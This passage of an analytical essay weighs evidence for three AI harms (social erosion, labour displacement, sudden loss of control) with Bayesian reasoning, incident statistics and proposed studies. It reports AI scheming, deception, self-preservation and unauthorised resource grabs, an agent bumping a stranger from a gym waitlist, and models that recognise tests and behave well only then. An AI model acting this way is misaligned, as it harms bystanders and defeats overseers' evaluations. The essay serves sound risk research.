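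A correct prediction does not favour one theory over another if both gave the outcome the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds between them stay the same.

### What two quiet years would show

Suppose two years pass without a serious control incident, defined as one that causes more than $1.4 billion in damage. The table uses invented numbers to apply Bayes's rule to three hypotheses. Under "hidden danger", AI systems conceal conflicting goals until they are likely to succeed. Under "visible build-up", failures grow visibly from small to large. Under "none is coming", the probability of two years without a serious incident is 0.95 rather than 1 because AI could still cause one very expensive accident that people soon contain.

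| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of two quiet years | Ratio against "none is coming" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden danger | 20% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 22% |
| Visible build-up | 30% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 19% |
| None is coming | 50% | 0.95 | 1 | 59% |

Relative to "none is coming", the quiet period barely lowers the odds of hidden danger but nearly halves the odds of visible build-up. The total probability of danger falls from 50% to 41%, so people would be right to worry somewhat less. But hidden danger, which gives no warning, becomes slightly more probable than before because visible build-up has become much less probable. Hidden danger now accounts for more than half of the remaining probability of danger.

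A serious incident would be much more informative than a quiet period. With the same numbers, it would double the odds of hidden danger and multiply the odds of visible build-up by ten, both relative to "none is coming".

At this rate, halving the odds of the hidden-danger theory would take about 26 quiet years, so the theory can look untestable. But the 0.90 is debatable. The models of 2026 left behind fake accounts, public messages and written reasoning, and someone who expects later models to leave almost as many traces might lower the figure to 0.60. The ratio would then be 0.63, and each quiet period would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

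### What each picture predicts

Because the three harms can all happen together, evidence of job loss is not evidence against the other two. A forecaster has to weigh the evidence for and against each harm separately, and then rank their probabilities at the same level of severity.

| Observation | Gradual social erosion | Labour displacement | Sudden loss of control | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
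| Hiring | No clear prediction | Falls in AI-exposed jobs, then in the jobs people switch to | No clear prediction | Payroll records, vacancy surveys |
| Labour's share of income | Falls if people lose economic influence | Falls for years | May not change beforehand | National accounts |
| Time with other people | Falls most among heavy AI users and their friends | Unclear: people gain free time but lose colleagues | No change beforehand | Time-use surveys |
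| Sizes of AI incidents | Many small harms | Few incidents | Largest losses grow, or one huge loss follows small ones | Incident databases, insurance claims |
| Behaviour in tests the model cannot recognise | Flatters users | Does the work as instructed | Deceives people or takes access when it expects to succeed | Developers, government institutes |
| Government responsiveness to voters | Falls | May rise at first as voters demand help | No change beforehand | Opinion polls matched with laws |
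| AI's share of economic output | Rises, with fewer decisions under human control | Rises as labour's share falls | No clear prediction | No official series |

The hiring gap in payroll records fits labour displacement, but it would be stronger evidence if hiring also fell in the jobs that young people take instead. A fall in labour's share of income would also support displacement. Kulveit and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this share has stayed around 60% of US output for over a century. A drop to 56% by 2030, as in the substantial scenario by Korinek and colleagues, could have other causes, since some measures of the share fell by several points after 2000, long before chatbots. A drop to 45%, as in their extreme scenario, would be very hard to explain without AI.

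Data on time spent with other people would usefully complement the loneliness data, because people who have grown used to having few friends may no longer report feeling lonely. The surveys would also have to record time spent talking to chatbots. If in-person contact fell equally among people who use AI heavily and people in places where hardly anyone does, AI would probably not be the cause.

### Measuring human influence

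Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output separately from that of labour and capital. They would also track the number of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Their cultural measures include the share of popular content that people create and the depth of people's relationships with AI. In politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still work. They would also measure AI's involvement in lobbying, which converts economic power into political power.

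AI's share of output could be a misleading measure of how much work AI has taken over. Statisticians would have to estimate that share, because national accounts record what an AI system earns as its owner's profit or as a payment to a supplier. The measured share could also fall while AI took over more work, if AI became cheaper fast enough.

Counting decisions avoids this problem, but a director who approves everything an AI system recommends still appears to be in charge. If directors overruled 10% of its recommendations last year and 0.1% this year, the AI may have improved or the directors may have stopped checking. A company could find out by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many the directors reject. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar proposal for "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether staff rely too much on AI.

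A ministry could go further and run a service without AI for a week. This would test whether people could take back control, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats as essential to deciding whether disempowerment is permanent. The paper also sketches a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that any score depends on whose interests and which kinds of influence count. A country where ten rich owners could overrule every AI system and nobody else could overrule any might therefore score high or low.

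Researchers disagree about how responsive governments were to ordinary citizens before AI. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed US policies with what the government did. After accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average voters' views had almost no effect. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies, which makes their influence hard to separate. The data ended in 2002, so finding low responsiveness today would show little about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts more specifically that governments will become less responsive as they depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Researchers could test this by checking whether responsiveness falls furthest where governments automate most.

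For the labour market, Bengio and colleagues suggest that policymakers monitor AI adoption, employment and wages by occupation, and the skills employers ask for. They offer no comparable list for human autonomy, and say that researchers lack methods to detect whether many individual losses of judgement are adding up to a wider social harm, a possibility they call highly speculative. Company data could help with part of this problem. OpenAI has reported possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.8 million people if the share is the same among its current users. Researchers can learn little from a single figure, but they could see whether dependence was spreading if companies published such figures every year and let outsiders check them.

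### Warning signs of loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal wrongly learned in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its warning scale runs from Level 0, with no signs anywhere, to Level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

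The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside research. But two indicators in the same system can be enough for Level 3, and the institute counted three in the worst case at the UK's AI Security Institute. If the same event can justify either rating, a forecaster cannot say how probable each rating is under any hypothesis, and so cannot calculate a likelihood ratio.

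Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors listed seven indicators, all of which had already appeared somewhere when the list was published, so another isolated example adds little. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that earlier studies do not establish which combination of behaviours would show that a system is approaching loss of control, and proposes 13 aspects of behaviour for evaluators to consider together.

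An AI system's opportunities to cause harm are easier to measure than its motives. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a system's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources it can access, and what it is allowed to do. A regulator could count the power grids and payment systems in which an AI agent can act without human approval. A rising count would show that a misaligned system could do more damage, but not that any system was misaligned.

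*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-replication. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. No study gave strong grounds to expect the same behaviour outside the laboratory. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it deceives them, it may be scheming or following the role they gave it. Both explanations predict the deception, so observing it barely favours either one (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

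The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and part of it is now out of date. It rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", but newer models often suspect that they are being tested.

Evidence from ordinary use doesn't depend on artificial settings. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but growing use of AI agents might. Nobody can tell whether incidents became more likely per task without knowing how many tasks agents performed.

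The count has continued to rise. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice the number in June. In one, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents that month, which may have prompted more people to post their own. The true number is probably much higher, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises it as important and describes it on X.

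The sizes of incidents may be better evidence than their number. Suppose incidents become rarer by a constant factor each time the damage rises tenfold. If the factor is 10, we would expect a thousand incidents above $1 million to include about one above $1 billion. If it is 3, we would expect about 37, and if it is 30, even one is unlikely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that incidents per use are falling while the largest losses are growing. Its examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. We would expect this pattern if harm builds up visibly, but a simpler explanation is that companies are giving AI more important work.

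Extrapolating from small failures to large ones is risky. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) tested this on 21 language models using a law from seismology, which says that earthquakes become rarer by a constant factor with each step up in magnitude. The researchers fitted the law to errors on easy questions, then used it to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models roughly correctly, but were far too low for 17 of them and far too high for none. Harder questions made errors of every severity more common. If companies move AI from airline refunds to power grids, relying on past incidents could similarly lead us to underestimate future ones.

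### Which harm, and how fast

Faster AI progress is mostly evidence about timing. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If it began to double every three months, people would have less time to prevent either mass job loss or an AI takeover, but the change would be weak evidence about which was more likely. Proof that agents follow their operators' wishes even when nobody is watching would make a takeover seem less likely however fast AI progressed, but would hardly affect forecasts of job loss.

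Slow trends do not rule out a sudden catastrophe. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which small random changes can push a system past a threshold and cause a very large jump in damage. Similarly, an electricity grid with shrinking spare capacity can work normally for years before one failed power station blacks out a whole region.

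Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A steady rise in minor incidents would therefore do little to distinguish gradual disempowerment from a takeover, since both could begin that way. It would be more useful to know how long people would need to recover from a failure. If a hospital could go back to human scheduling in a day in 2026 but would need a year in 2030, any failure then would do more damage and give people less chance to correct it.

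The variety of systems in use also affects how quickly harm could spread. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that fail for different reasons. If most banks and ministries came to rely on the same two models, one flaw could affect them all on the same day.

Jedlička expects public resistance. If protests led several countries to restore human control over important decisions, and those countries did not fall behind, permanent disempowerment would become much less likely. It would become more likely if competition from abroad made those countries drop the restrictions within a year.

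### Where the evidence runs out

Some of the most striking observations barely distinguish between the three pictures. Suppose a national tax office replaces most of its staff with AI agents. Someone who expects labour displacement would predict this because the agents are cheaper, someone who expects gradual disempowerment because the state comes to need fewer people, and someone who expects a takeover because AI systems gain access to important institutions. It would be more informative to know whether the former staff found comparable work, whether ministers still reject the agents' advice, and whether any agent uses its access for something nobody asked for.

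Slow harms also lack a good comparison group. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. But comparing friendship in these places would mostly measure differences in wealth, age and family life. Comparing users with non-users in one country fails if the non-users are affected too, because their friends have all turned to chatbots. A comparison of 2026 with 2019 would include the effects of the pandemic and remote work.

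A sudden, catastrophic loss of control has never happened, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk were 50% a year, four years would pass without a catastrophe one time in 16. Showing with 95% confidence that a constant risk was below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. The risk is also not constant, because each new generation of models may be more dangerous or safer than the last. For human extinction, the lack of past cases is even less reassuring, because nobody would be alive to observe one.

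Researchers cannot responsibly fill this gap with realistic experiments. Letting a model try to spread across the real internet would show whether it could, but might cause the disaster the experiment was meant to prevent. Uuk and colleagues add that people might be unable to detect the worst incidents, trace them to an AI system or recover from them. Testing parts separately can also miss the danger. Chin draws on the theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex system combine to cause a disaster even though each part seems to work as intended.

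Studying near-misses could partly address this problem. Since 1979, the US nuclear regulator has estimated how close individual incidents at power stations came to damaging a reactor's core. Investigators could make similar estimates for AI incidents. For example, a maintainer refused malicious code in 2026, and investigators could estimate how often maintainers would accept such code and what the model could then have reached. The method works only for disasters that resemble the near-misses. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may choose useless or harmful policies, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed.

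### Three studies that could change the ranking

The closer the harms are in probability, the weaker the evidence needed to change their ranking. The invented forecaster at the start gave labour displacement a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years and loss of control 8%. Observing something 1.3 times as probable if loss of control will cause a catastrophe as if it won't would be enough to reverse that order. She gave loss of control a 5% chance of an irreversible outcome and the other two harms 1% each. To lower loss of control to 1% as well, she would need to observe something about five times as probable if it won't have an irreversible outcome as if it will.

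The most informative study of loss of control would test models in situations they cannot distinguish from real work. Researchers could copy real work sessions, add a chance to gain access or mislead someone, and discard any session in which the model's reasoning or internal computations showed signs that it suspected a test. Suppose a dangerous model would take such a chance 10% of the time and a safe one 0.1%. Fifty sessions in which the model never took the chance would then be about 185 times as probable with the safe model as with the dangerous one. If the dangerous model recognised every test and behaved well for that reason, those fifty sessions would be about equally probable with either model.

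The opportunities would also have to look worth taking, because a system waiting for a better chance might ignore small ones. If models from several developers took none of them, the probability of a takeover would fall, but by a factor much smaller than 185, since later models could differ. If a model passed ordinary tests but took one in ten of the disguised opportunities, that would be strong evidence of hidden danger and would probably move loss of control above labour displacement in the forecaster's catastrophic column.

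To study labour displacement, researchers need to follow the people employers did not hire. In a country with detailed records, such as Denmark, they could link job applications to tax data and compare people who applied to firms just after those firms adopted AI with similar applicants to other firms. If the two groups earned the same after two years, the harm would look temporary. If the first group still earned much less after five years, and older workers began to show the same gap, a catastrophe would become more likely. If another million young people began to lose $10,000 a year with each passing year, their cumulative losses would reach $100 billion in the fourth year.

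A three-year trial in schools would be the best test of social erosion. Researchers could recruit 200 schools and randomly assign half to a programme that helps families keep children off companion apps. They would measure pupils' friendships, time together, and ability to settle quarrels and make decisions without AI. Assigning whole schools would also capture effects on children who never use the apps but whose friends do. With 100 pupils per school, the trial could probably detect a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations.

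If the programme sharply reduced use of the apps but the schools hardly differed after three years, social erosion among teenagers would look like a widespread but mild harm. A gap that widened every year would suggest a more serious harm. If the gap also persisted after the other pupils gave up the apps, the forecaster would have reason to raise her 1% estimate for irreversible harm, especially if those pupils had become less able to make decisions without AI.
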